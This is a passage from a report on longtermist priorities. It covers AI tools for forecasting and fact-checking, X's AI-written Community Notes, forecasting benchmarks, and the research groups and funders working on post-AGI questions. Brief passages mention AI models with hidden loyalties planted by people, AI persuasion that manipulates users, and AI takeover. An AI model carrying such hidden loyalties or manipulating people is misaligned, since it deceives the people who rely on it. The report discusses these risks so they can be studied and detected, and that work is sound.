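Much of this agenda would be worthwhile even if nobody cared about distant generations. Coups and authoritarian governments harm people alive today, so voters have reason to want several suppliers of military AI and limits on what company executives can do with it. Workers have an interest in how governments tax AI and share the proceeds. Courts will need to decide who pays when an AI agent causes harm, whatever happens to digital minds later. If some AI systems can already suffer, their welfare matters now too.

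The character of AI models affects everyone who asks them for advice. Legislators have long used expiry dates for laws they are unsure about. MacAskill also includes preventing pandemics and nuclear wars that could kill billions of people without causing extinction. Most people would want to prevent these disasters because of the immediate deaths alone. Longtermists used to give them lower priority than threats to the whole species, but MacAskill thinks they could destroy today's democracies and leave survivors less trusting and open-minded.

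Companies that want to mine asteroids need to know what they can own, but almost nobody has a near-term reason to care who gets other star systems or whether AIs that don't yet exist should have voting rights. Work on these last two questions depends most heavily on the longtermist case and on the belief that early decisions about them will last.

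## AI tools for reasoning and collective decisions as a funding priority

A government that has to decide whether AIs may vote, or who may mine the Moon, will probably ask an AI for advice. AI for epistemics is work on AI tools that help people and institutions find out what is true, forecast, deliberate and reach agreement. Epistemics means how, and how well, people form beliefs. One such tool might estimate the chance of a new pandemic next year, another might check claims on social media, and a third might search for a treaty that two rival countries would both sign.

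### From better tools to better decisions

Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, made much of the early case for this work in two essays. In Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), he explains how AI could become a better source of advice than human experts. People might be able to verify that an AI reports its findings honestly, which is hard to do with a person. AI labour would also be cheap, so people could investigate difficult questions much more thoroughly. Because researchers can control what an AI has seen, they could also test it on past events that human experts would already know about. For example, they could train a model only on text written before 2020, ask it about events in 2021, and find out which ways of reasoning most often give the right answer.

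An accurate tool helps only if people have it in time, consult it and then act differently. Suppose a forecasting tool has a 50% chance of being ready before a government makes a major decision about AI. If it is ready, there is a 40% chance that ministers consult it, and if they do, a 25% chance that they change their minds. The tool then has a 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 5% chance of changing the decision. If the main problem is that ministers don't trust the tool, making it more accurate may do little good.

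Finnveden expects the benefits to be large because he attributes most of the risk of extinction and AI takeover to "unforced errors". Very few powerful people want either outcome, but many may underestimate the danger. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), he writes that he would more than halve his estimate of the chance of AI takeover if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it. If the risk were 10%, that would remove more than five percentage points. No single tool could achieve this, but a hundredth of the effect would be 0.05 percentage points, or 500 times the one-in-a-million reduction in Beckstead's calculation.

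Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt cover a wider range of tools in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). They argue that people facing a major risk have to see it coming, agree on what to do, and do it. Forecasting and fact-checking tools help people see it coming. To help people agree, AI could explore a huge number of possible deals, or process each side's secrets without revealing them to the other. It could also inspect weapons sites for treaty violations without revealing anything else it saw. Tools for carrying out the plan include automated research on AI safety and systems that stop people from synthesising dangerous viruses.

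The same tools may help with both survival and flourishing. If a forecast leads an AI company to delay a dangerous system, survival becomes more likely. Finnveden also expects AI to help people think about morality, for example by showing what a moral principle would lead to in practice or by predicting which ways of deliberating will go wrong. Better decisions about digital minds or lock-in would make the future more valuable if humanity survives.

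Suppose that in MacAskill and Trammell's model, S is 80% and F is 10%, and a set of tools raises S by 0.5 percentage points and F by 0.2 points. The expected value of the future would rise from 0.08 to about 0.082, and about three-quarters of the gain would come from the smaller improvement in F. Someone unsure whether survival or flourishing matters more could therefore support these tools without settling the question, as long as the tools do help with both.

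### Why timing matters

General progress in AI will eventually make most of these tools possible. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think it is realistic to bring a tool forward by a few weeks or months if companies already want to build it, and by many months or even years if it has less commercial appeal. They doubt that anyone could bring an important application forward by decades.

A few months could matter if they change the order in which capabilities arrive. Suppose AI that can design a pandemic virus is 24 months away, and an AI screening system that would catch the virus is 27 months away. If researchers finish the screening system four months early, it arrives one month before the virus-designing AI instead of three months after.

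People could speed up a tool's development by collecting training data, creating a benchmark for developers to compete on, or designing an interface that officials find easy to use. They could also persuade AI companies to reserve computing power for this work, which will matter more as AI does more of the research. One group can do most of this without permission, whereas delaying a dangerous technology often requires many groups to agree. In March 2025, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt thought that about 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on such tools, and that the share could later rise above half.

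Another reason to start early, according to Finnveden, is that trust takes time to build. An organisation that has made accurate public forecasts for five years will have more influence in a crisis than one that opened last month. It is also easier to agree on a method before anyone knows what answers it will give. A government and its opposition might both promise to take an AI's economic forecasts seriously while each expects them to support its own policies. Once the forecasts clearly favour one side, the other has a reason to call the AI unreliable.

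### The Future of Life Foundation's fellowship

In 2025, the Future of Life Foundation (FLF), which helps to start new organisations, ran the 12-week *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* to turn these ideas into prototypes. It lasted from 14 July to 3 October and paid each fellow $25,000 to $50,000. Fellows planned and built pilot versions of tools for coordination and for understanding complex situations, and could work in a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area. At the end they presented their work to possible funders, including FLF.

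FLF justified the programme mainly by the danger that leaders would misunderstand fast-moving events and make catastrophic mistakes. But its researcher Oliver Sourbut describes the foundation's aim as reducing large-scale risks "while steering to a flourishing future" (*Oliver Sourbut*, a profile for the research training programme MATS).

In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, an organiser said that several of the fellowship's projects were continuing, in several cases with FLF's support, and that FLF hadn't decided whether to run more fellowships. The continuing projects are the best evidence of what the fellowship achieved. They are a reasonable result for a 12-week programme, but they don't show that the tools helped anyone make a better decision.

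FLF later announced a competition for ways of using AI to build reliable knowledge bases about real controversies. The announcement, Sourbut and Jacobson's *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs*, offered about $200,000 in prizes, with $5,000 to $50,000 for each winner. Because a competition like this pays for results rather than time, it may attract people who couldn't leave their jobs for three months.

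### AI-written Community Notes

Fact-checking on the social network X provides much better data. Community Notes lets volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. An algorithm selects notes that people who usually disagree find helpful, and X shows these notes to everyone. In September 2025, X began letting outside developers submit notes written by AI, but people still do all the rating.

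FLF helped pay for one of the first AI writers of Community Notes. In *World's First AI Community Note*, Nathan Young thanks FLF and the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, and doubts that he would have done the work without their money. His program sent a post to an AI search tool, drafted a note from the results, and checked that the web page it cited supported the note. Another filter then removed notes on sarcastic posts and notes that mostly agreed with the post. People saw the notes more than 700,000 times in three weeks, although Young called the program mediocre and was still trying to filter out bad notes.

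Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested whether people prefer notes written by AI. They built an AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

The AI did worse on a simple count, with about 13% of its notes shown under the post, compared with 18% of the human notes. But X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so human writers usually had a head start. The typical human note received 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the typical AI note, and X's algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero.

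Li and Bakker therefore also looked at individual ratings, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Politically neutral raters gave human notes about 0.79 on average and AI notes about 0.10 more. The advantage was almost as large among left-leaning raters, but Li and Bakker's estimates imply an advantage of only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. AI notes did particularly well on posts about health and conspiracy theories, and had little or no advantage on those about AI-generated content.

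Another comparison used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes again scored higher, at 0.21 on X's scale against 0.18 for the volunteers' notes. A slightly larger share of the AI notes would also have qualified for display, but this difference could easily have been due to chance. The AI notes were therefore at least as good as the volunteers' and probably somewhat better, although raters may have learned from one note before judging the next.

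By the summer of 2026, AI was writing most of the Community Notes that people saw on X. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter et al., 2026) describes X's own AI writer, which follows the same rules as AI writers built by outside developers. It predicts which posts are likely to receive a helpful note, writes several drafts, submits the best, and deletes notes that are getting poor ratings. In June 2026, it produced 52% of all notes rated helpful while using only 22% of the volunteers' ratings.

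X limits how many notes an AI writer can submit by its hit rate:

Hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) ÷ all notes

A writer's hit rate is its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, divided by its total, which includes notes on which raters haven't agreed. A writer with 15 helpful notes, 5 unhelpful ones and 80 undecided has a hit rate of 10% and can submit 50 notes a day. At 20%, the limit rises to 500, so developers gain more from being selective than from submitting as many notes as they can.

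Miller and colleagues report that the number of helpful notes per day, from people and AI together, rose by 86% in the year after X began letting AI write notes. If AI's share in September was at least its June level of 52%, people were writing at most 89 helpful notes for every 100 they had written before. Most of the AI notes would therefore be additional, though some may have replaced human work. Notes also seem to affect what people share, as Miller and colleagues cite research that found a 46% drop in reposts after a note appeared.

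This success has also concentrated power over the notes. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. It warned that the choice of topics and languages now reflects how a few people set up their software. The volunteers can reject bad notes, but rating can't fill gaps in coverage. They also judge whether a note is helpful, which isn't quite the same as judging whether it is true. A true note on a bitterly divided subject may not convince people on both sides, though a false one seldom will either.

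### How good AI forecasting is now

Forecasting is easier to measure than fact-checking because the outcome eventually becomes known. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70%, forecasting 70% gives an average score of 0.21, while exaggerating to 90% gives 0.25, so the scoring rule rewards people for saying what they really believe.

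Forecasting scores still depend on how hard the questions are. Scott Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a perfect record means little if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Researchers therefore have people and AI systems answer the same questions.

The forecasting site Metaculus does this in *FutureEval*, which offers developers of forecasting bots $175,000 in prizes a year. A typical question in the spring of 2026 was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Each season, Metaculus compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of professional forecasters chosen for their record. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's scores, where zero is a tie and a negative score means the professionals won.

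| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Clear win for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap is so small that two equally good teams would show one at least as large about 93% of the time. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, human professionals took the top four places, but they held only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. Scores also depend heavily on which bots are chosen. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so a minister who asked an ordinary bot would get much worse advice than these results suggest.

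Other comparisons have produced similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that the best AI systems had probably matched elite human forecasters on the institute's benchmark. A year earlier, the forecaster Robert de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but he changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). On 20 August, a bot led the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, and bots held five of the top ten places.

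*The copier line* makes the ForecastBench result less impressive. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price estimates the probability, and the forecasters can see that price. The paper compared 527 forecasters on the benchmark with simply copying the price, and found that 442 did worse and none demonstrably did better. An official who can look up a market price may therefore gain little from an AI forecast of the same event. AI could add much more on questions that no market covers, such as how a proposed treaty would affect the risk of war, but its accuracy is also hardest to check on those questions.

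### Coefficient Giving closes its Forecasting Fund

Philanthropic funding for forecasting became less certain just as AI forecasters were improving. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, had a forecasting fund that gave away $15.9 million in 2025. Its *Request for Proposals* then invited applications by 6 February 2026 for work on AI. The funder planned to spend $8 million to $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $1 million for projects lasting six months to two years.

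The request covered two areas. "AI for forecasting" included forecasting bots, tools that explain a forecast, and tools that break a vague question into specific ones whose answers can be checked against events. "AI for sound reasoning" included fact-checkers, programs that trace a claim to its original source, and tests of whether AI systems are truthful, consistent and aware of their own limits. Coefficient Giving was more confident about forecasting and expected to fund more projects in that area.

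On 25 February, less than three weeks after the deadline for applications, Coefficient Giving announced it was winding down the Forecasting Fund. It promised to finish reviewing them but expected to support fewer projects than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March. Coefficient Giving said it would continue to make key forecasting grants through other funds, such as its transformative AI fund.

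It gave no reason in either announcement. The change did not amount to a rejection of AI for epistemics. The Forecasting Fund had paid for forecasting platforms, tournaments and research on methods as well as AI tools. In March, *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a funding notice from CSDE, a research centre at the University of Washington, still listed AI for epistemics and forecasting among the subjects on which the funder would support courses, fellowships and conferences.

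In April, effective altruists debated whether forecasting had ever deserved so much money. One critic was glad that the fund had closed, but didn't much care which fund the grants came from and expected the spending to continue. The critic predicted that Coefficient Giving would provide at least $5 million a year in 2026 and 2027. Another participant thought that forecasting grants would become more useful because the other funds would presumably judge them by the same standards as their other grants, so a forecasting project would have to compete with, for example, a project on AI safety.

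Coefficient Giving begins its case for forecasting by noting that people talk about risk vaguely. When an adviser says a war will "probably" not happen, nobody knows whether this means a 60% or a 90% chance of avoiding it. With numbers, people can check later whose predictions deserve trust. The funder says explicit forecasts have transformed finance and sports, and it asks its own staff to predict how grants will turn out.

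Unlike investors, however, ministers may not benefit directly from a better estimate. Coefficient Giving acknowledged this problem in its request for proposals. If a candidate's chance of winning an election rises from 45% to 60%, most people have no reason to do anything differently. It therefore preferred conditional forecasts, such as how far emissions would fall under a particular carbon tax. This seems the right response to the critics, but it means that a forecasting project should have to show who will use its results, not only that its forecasts are accurate.

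### Would companies build the tools anyway?

The rapid progress in AI forecasting is awkward for funders who hoped to speed it up. When Coefficient Giving published its request, it expected AI to match top forecasters soon. AI had probably done so by July, five months after applications closed, so the new grants can have contributed little. Companies also have plenty of reason to keep improving AI forecasting. One of them, Preseen, which De Neufville works with, came third in the spring Metaculus Cup. Fact-checking on X followed a similar course. Donors paid for an early AI writer, but within a year the platform's own system was producing half of the helpful notes.

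Finnveden had anticipated this difficulty. He advised people to avoid problems that more computing power will solve by itself or that companies already spend heavily on. He suggested experiments to test which kinds of argument help people reach the truth when nobody can easily check the answer.

Coefficient Giving similarly expected companies to stop their models from inventing court cases, because customers would notice, but not to remove subtle biases that do no commercial harm. Some evidence supports this concern. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users gave higher ratings than usual to conversations that might distort their judgement, so a company that follows its ratings could make such problems worse. Public tests of truthfulness might give companies a reason to compete on it, and they cost little compared with training a model.

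By April 2026, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden were arguing in Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* that once AI automates research and development, anyone willing to use enough computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly. If so, a prototype made today may soon be obsolete, while a reputation for honesty or a good set of test questions could keep its value. This favours funding independent evaluators over another forecasting bot.

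### Persuasion and pressure

An AI that understands why people hold a belief can correct their mistakes or exploit them. Finnveden expects AI to become much better than humans at persuasion, partly because it will have had far more conversations than any person. People may then need AI assistants to protect them from manipulation, but some might ask their assistants to block every argument against their religion or politics, and so could never discover that they were wrong. Some communities might also pressure their members to use such filters.

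Finnveden aims to make AI better at persuading people of true claims than of false ones. In one test he cites, models already seemed to be more persuasive when arguing for true claims. He also suggests laws that forbid companies to accept payment for making an AI favour someone, or that stop an AI from telling different audiences contradictory things. But he warns that a law against false statements could become a political weapon if the government decided what was false.

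Community Notes is designed so that a writer can't get a note displayed by convincing only one side, which makes skill at rousing supporters of little use. Private conversations with a chatbot have no such check because nobody else sees the argument. The person most affected may also be the least able to notice a problem.

Tools for cooperation carry different risks. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that these tools could help a small group seize power and keep it. Technology that lets a country make binding promises also lets it make binding threats, and Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even a few threats could ruin an otherwise good future. A treaty that nobody can break might also lock in a mistake. Negotiation tools could therefore improve the chance of survival and still make flourishing less likely.

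Work on these tools could also speed up AI in general, for example by producing useful training data. Coefficient Giving decided that its programme was too small, and too focused on specific uses, for this harm to outweigh the benefit. That argument is convincing for a $10 million programme in an industry that spends vastly more, but it would be less so if a third of the people working on existential risk moved into the area, as Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommended.

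### AI may be better at mathematics than at philosophy

AI could invent dangerous technology long before it can give good advice about how to use it. Finnveden distinguishes "building", which includes coding and biotechnology, from "understanding", which includes forecasting, strategy and philosophy. Builders usually find out quickly whether something works, and they can often use precise mathematical models and divide a problem into separate parts. Questions of strategy and philosophy tend to involve messy evidence from many fields, and people's political loyalties influence their answers.

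AI's record in 2026 only partly fits this division. AI has solved important open problems in mathematics, as we would expect from Finnveden's argument. But it has also become about as good as professionals at forecasting, which he classed as understanding. Developers can check the answers and train on the results in forecasting, as they can in mathematics and coding, so the quality of the feedback seems to matter more than the subject.

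If that is right, philosophy may remain difficult for AI, because no event will settle whether a digital mind deserves a vote, or whether a galaxy of blissful beings is better than a varied civilisation. Finnveden hopes that researchers can find methods of reasoning that work on questions with known answers and then apply them to questions without any. Some research has begun, including a project described in MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, in which fellows create datasets of conceptual problems and test whether training on them makes AI reason better. But someone has to judge the answers in those datasets, and philosophers often disagree about them. Wei Dai's worry that nobody knows how to make reliable progress in philosophy applies to the people training the AI as well as to the AI.

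An AI adviser that is weak at philosophy could still be useful if it knew its limits. *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion* suggests that a strategically competent AI might recognise that it isn't good enough at alignment or philosophy for rapid self-improvement to be safe, and advise people to pause. This would protect humanity's options without requiring the AI to answer the hard questions. But a company racing to build superintelligence has little reason to train an AI to object, or to listen if it does.

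For now, the tools are better suited to work on survival than to work on flourishing. Many threats to survival depend on facts that forecasters can estimate and later check. Flourishing depends much more on moral questions, where it is hard to tell whether a tool is improving people's judgement or only making them more confident.

### When better information doesn't change the decision

One commenter on Forethought's newsletter described good collective understanding as roughly the product of how hard people try to understand and how well they are able to. If a government scores 0.2 for effort and 0.5 for ability, each on a scale from 0 to 1, the product is 0.1. Tools that raised its ability to 0.9 would increase the product to 0.18, while raising its effort to 0.6 without new tools would increase it to 0.3.

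Finnveden is fairly optimistic that people will make the effort to learn the truth. He thinks they often choose to if someone presents the choice clearly enough, and that they reject the truth mainly when they can't tell which methods to trust. This seems more plausible for a minister with no strong view on a pandemic treaty than for a chief executive whose company depends on continuing to build AI. Finnveden also sees a danger that this effort will decline, because leaders with badly mistaken beliefs have tended to lose influence, and this may stop if AI makes all their decisions for them.

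People can also understand a danger and still be unable to avoid it, for example when an AI company would gain little safety by stopping alone. A way to check that its competitors have also stopped might help such a company, while a better forecast would not. The case for AI for epistemics is therefore stronger if the field includes tools for negotiation and verification, even though forecasting and fact-checking have produced most of the measured results so far.

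Finnveden wanted researchers to demonstrate good AI advice to governments and leading AI companies early, so that these institutions would be ready to use it when the stakes were highest. Coefficient Giving favoured applicants who could show that important decision-makers wanted their product. Researchers could directly test whether AI advice changes decisions by giving AI forecasts to some officials and not others, then comparing what they decide. The 46% drop in reposts shows that people will act on a note when they only have to refrain from sharing something, but persuading a government to give up a lead in AI would be much harder.

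## Research groups and funders behind the new work

Much of the research on better futures, post-AGI governance and AI for epistemics comes from one organisation, Forethought, which began work in mid-2024 and planned to employ about 13 people in 2026. Three older groups that studied such questions, two institutes at Oxford and a team at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), no longer exist.

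### A list of projects and two closures

*Non-alignment project ideas for making transformative AI go well* (Finnveden, January 2024) was an early sign of the change. It listed projects that would be especially valuable if AI transformed the world within ten years, but that weren't mainly about aligning or controlling AI. The projects fell into five groups. One would prepare governments for technology that advances at least 30 times as fast as it does now. Others covered epistemics, the rights of digital minds, and ways to help AI systems and the people who use them bargain and cooperate.

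The remaining group, backup plans for misaligned AI, was more unusual. If people can't keep control of AI, they may still be able to influence what kind of AI takes over. Finnveden suggested studying which features of an AI's personality are easiest to change. He thought most projects on the list would be worthwhile even if alignment were guaranteed. He also wrote that few of the ideas were originally his, so others must already have been discussing them.

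A later forum post, *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI*, cited his list and called for work on making humanity wiser in a world with powerful AI. Its author used "wisdom" to mean careful moral reflection more than skill at forecasting. The author had no great ideas for keeping AI away from bad actors, but was excited that MacAskill might work in this area.

The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, closed on 16 April 2024. It was best known for research on existential risk, but its own list of key papers also includes Ord's work on moral trade and on humanity's long-term trajectory. According to the institute, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring or raising money from 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts of its remaining staff. If the institute's account is accurate, the closure doesn't show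 that donors had lost interest.

The Global Priorities Institute opened at Oxford in 2018. According to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* page, Open Philanthropy gave it a first grant of £2 million, and two private donors promised another £2 million. Its philosophers, economists and psychologists studied how to do the most good. They included MacAskill, who helped found the institute, and Thorstad, who criticised the calculations behind the case for preventing extinction. The institute closed at the end of July 2025, and its published history gives no reason.

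Finnveden and Davidson had worked on Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations team, which wrote influential reports on when advanced AI might arrive. Open Philanthropy merged the team into another research team.

These losses changed where researchers work and how others check their research. The Global Priorities Institute published many of its papers in peer-reviewed journals, while Forethought mostly publishes reports on its own website. Self-publishing is much faster, which is important if AGI may be only a few years away, but fewer independent experts examine an argument before readers act on it.

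### Forethought

MacAskill and Davidson founded Forethought with Max Dalton and Amrit Sidhu-Brar. They built it from an older charity, the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, but closed that charity's fellowships and considered the new team a separate project. Forethought launched publicly in March 2025 with *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. At the time, the founders thought AI would probably be doing most AI research within two to eight years.

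They took the Future of Humanity Institute and the Worldview Investigations team as their models, and chose to stay small. They wanted to hire from the few people with the best records on hard questions about AI, and to write for specialists in companies, think tanks and government instead of working directly with politicians. Senior researchers could choose their own subjects and disagree in public. They disagree about gradual disempowerment, for example. One team member, who thought people with AI assistants would probably see it coming and act, said Moorhouse and Davidson were quite worried about it.

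The organisation grew quickly, though it remained small. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* set out two budgets for 2026.

| | Baseline | Expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 2026 | $4.1 million | $5.1 million |
| Full-time staff | 12.93 | 16.02 |
| Donations needed to last until June 2027 | $2.4 million | $3.9 million |

Both budgets come to about $320,000 per full-time employee, including pay, overheads and programme costs. Forethought already had enough money for the baseline budget until mid-December 2026. The larger appeal would pay for about three more people until the following summer.

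By August 2026, Forethought was using its *Careers* page to invite researchers to work from offices in Oxford or Berkeley. The subjects listed there included the resources of deep space, a more concrete strategy for reaching viatopia, and when people should hand decisions to AI. Forethought also offered visiting researchers places for three to 12 months in its *(Senior) Research Fellow* advertisement. Younger researchers can work with Forethought through MATS, whose *Forethought* page lists better futures among the mentoring topics.

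Forethought published over 20 papers in its first year. Its 2026 output was more varied. In March, MacAskill and Moorhouse published a list of practical projects, and MacAskill and Davidson wrote about the character of AI models. In November, Forethought released a podcast on whether the United States could use its lead in rocket launches to keep rivals out of space. That month it also published an essay on why some AI models keep improving when they use far more computing power on a task than they did in training.

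Much of Forethought's research isn't about flourishing. Its work on the speed of AI progress is useful for planning almost anything to do with AI, and it also studies whether people could make deals with misaligned AIs to prevent a takeover. Its budget is therefore a poor measure of spending on better futures work. For example, if half its staff time went to flourishing, that work would account for about $2 million of the baseline budget.

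### Has Forethought changed anything?

Forethought says on its *Donate* page that its research led Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, to create a venture capital fund for AI safety. It also says that its paper on AI tools informed the Future of Life Foundation's call for fellows, and that it advises staff at leading AI companies. Stefan Torges works full time on getting people to act on Forethought's research. He has focused on AI-enabled coups, including ways to check AI systems for hidden loyalties.

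The AI safety researcher Ethan Perez wrote that Forethought's work had been among the biggest influences on his research and had led him and his collaborators to new subjects. His comment appears on the funding site Manifund, below Forethought's *Research on how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI systems*.

A commenter called Serhat was much less impressed, and complained that Forethought's conclusions were stronger than its evidence. One of its papers estimates whether AI that improves its own software would cause faster and faster progress. The answer depends largely on how much software improves for each increase in research effort. Estimates of this for computer vision run from 0.8 to 2.4, and progress speeds up only above 1, so the evidence is consistent with both answers. Serhat also objected that the coups paper identifies plausible threats without showing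 how likely they are. He added that views and citations don't show that any real risk has fallen, and asked what result would convince Forethought that a major part of its research was wrong.

Nobody can run an experiment on AI-enabled coups, and a group that studies problems before they appear will have few results to show. Outsiders could still check, for example, whether an AI company adopts a test for hidden loyalties and whether the test finds loyalties that researchers have deliberately planted. Forethought's work on coups could meet that standard within a few years, but its work on the distant future could not.

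### Other groups

Researchers on gradual disempowerment have formed a loose network rather than one large organisation. Kulveit leads a research group in Prague, and Duvenaud works at the University of Toronto. In July 2025 they helped organise a workshop in Vancouver on whether any good, stable societies are possible after AGI. Their co-author Raymond Douglas has spoken at a Forethought seminar.

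Work on digital minds has more dedicated institutional support. Eleos AI, a small non-profit led by the philosopher Robert Long, studies whether AI systems could have wellbeing and what companies should do about it. Long was first author on *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), written with researchers from several institutions, including one from the Global Priorities Institute.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that also works on animals and global health, had a core budget for 2026 of $7.5 million without any growth. Its digital minds team expected to spend about $825,000 in 2025, including on work comparing causes. That year, the team built a model that combines different theories of consciousness to assess AI systems, and made what Rethink Priorities called the first systematic estimate of how many digital minds might exist by 2050.

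For 2026, it planned a new programme on AI cognition and wanted $130,000 to study how laws and society should respond if AI becomes conscious. It expected to spend about $915,000 on insects and other invertebrates by the end of that year. It was also starting an AI strategy team, which had spent only about $25,000 in 2025 and could use another $525,000. New work on these questions can therefore begin inside an existing charity rather than a new one.

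The Center on Long-Term Risk tries to prevent futures with enormous amounts of suffering, mainly by studying how powerful AI systems could avoid conflict and cooperate. This work counts as work on flourishing in MacAskill and Trammell's model, though the centre was working on suffering long before they proposed it. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (Cook, 2025), the centre asked donors for $400,000 to complete its 2026 budget.

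### 80,000 Hours and the age of AGI

In March 2025, the careers charity 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. This included work beyond alignment, and its new ranking of the world's most pressing problems placed extreme concentration of power second. Forethought reports that 80,000 Hours named Forethought's research as one of the main influences on the ranking. However, Forethought's profile of William MacAskill lists him as a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, which makes the ranking weaker evidence of outside support.

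MacAskill made a similar proposal to the whole movement in an October 2025 essay, *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*. He wanted effective altruism to take on the transition to a post-AGI society as a major new mission while continuing its older work. This differed from two common attitudes he had noticed. Some people thought the movement had done its job by drawing attention to AI and could now fade away. Others wanted it to return to global health, animal welfare and persuading people to give.

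He gave rough targets. About 15% of effective altruists should work mainly on newer causes, such as AI character, AI welfare, human power grabs and space governance, and the share should later rise to 30% or more. These causes should also make up at least 30% of what the movement teaches newcomers. He thought people who entered these areas would generally do more good than additional AI safety researchers.

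One of MacAskill's reasons was the difference in opportunities. A new technical safety researcher at some companies could earn around $1 million a year, including shares, and training programmes prepared many people for such jobs. Almost nothing similar existed for people interested in the rights of digital minds. MacAskill accepted that the lack of opportunities also limited how fast such areas could grow. He compared them to work on AI takeover in about 2014, and expected most people to take other jobs first and switch later.

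He thought universities were an especially good place to start. A typical member of a student group is about 20 and needs around three years to begin contributing to AI safety, so they would start in 2028 at the earliest. If AGI arrives soon, that may be too late to help with alignment, but questions about power and rights will remain open for longer.

### Objections to MacAskill's proposal

Several readers of the essay liked its aims but doubted that effective altruists were ready to carry them out. One thought work on digital minds and AI character might well matter as much as AI safety, but said the work offered few mentors and little feedback. Newcomers, in this reader's view, could easily do nothing useful or send a young field in the wrong direction. The same reader suspected that effective altruists overrate speculative philosophy because they enjoy it.

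Another commenter, who worked on gradual disempowerment, worried that effective altruists often reason about individuals and consequences, which may be a poor way to understand how power moves from people to institutions, or what counts as one AI. The commenter wouldn't choose to double the number of people working on these subjects if they were all inclined to judge actions by their consequences. MacAskill replied that effective altruism shouldn't be the only centre for this work, but that hardly anyone else was doing it. He pointed out that the earliest work on alignment came almost entirely from the same communities.

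His reply is convincing on whether effective altruists should start the field, but the danger remains that whoever starts a field chooses its questions. Funders could reduce that danger fairly cheaply by paying political scientists, lawyers and historians to join early.

Wei Dai's more basic objection was that some of the problems might be impossible to solve in time without pausing AI development for decades. He added that people who build careers on having solutions may become overconfident and resist a pause. MacAskill answered that he also favours slowing down, but that the first months of delay are the most valuable. He suggested that extending a delay from six months to one year might be worth at least as much as extending it from ten years to 20, and would be much easier to achieve.

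Dai replied that this changes if people have to solve several problems at once. He gave a formula for the chance of success after a pause of x years:

f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10)

The chance of solving one problem is 50% without a pause, 75% after ten years and 87.5% after 20, so the second decade adds half as much as the first. But if a good future requires solving four such problems, all independent, the chances are about 6%, 32% and 59%, and the second decade adds slightly more than the first. The example shows that long pauses can keep their value, not that short ones are useless. Neither Dai nor MacAskill has data on how hard the problems are.

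MacAskill had conceded that his argument might seem very weak to someone who thinks AI takeover is almost certain. Ord disagreed. In his example, takeover has a 90% chance, and a world that avoids it has a 90% chance of wasting most of its potential, so the chance of a near-best future is 1%. Eliminating either risk raises that chance to 10%, but halving both raises it to 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%. MacAskill offered a less favourable case, in which takeover has a 90% chance and the other problems would lose half the future's value. Eliminating takeover risk then raises expected value from 5% to 50%, while halving both losses raises it to only 41%, though he thought halving both would still be easier.

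A commenter who works on AI tools at Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, disagreed with this way of dividing the problem. The commenter thought superintelligence would almost certainly take decisions out of human hands, for good or ill, so most of the new causes matter only if they help people build friendly superintelligence. The commenter also thought futures that lose a large part of their value, but not nearly all of it, were unlikely. This view is close to Dichotomy, and people who hold it will see most of MacAskill's list as either part of AI safety or a distraction.

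The essay also reopened an argument about who leads effective altruism. One former student organiser complained that the movement had no way to hold its leaders to account after the collapse of FTX, and that MacAskill still had a lot of influence. But Claire Zabel, who had argued in 2022 that recruiters should put less emphasis on effective altruism and longtermism, agreed with MacAskill that people had since taken this too far.

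### Who pays

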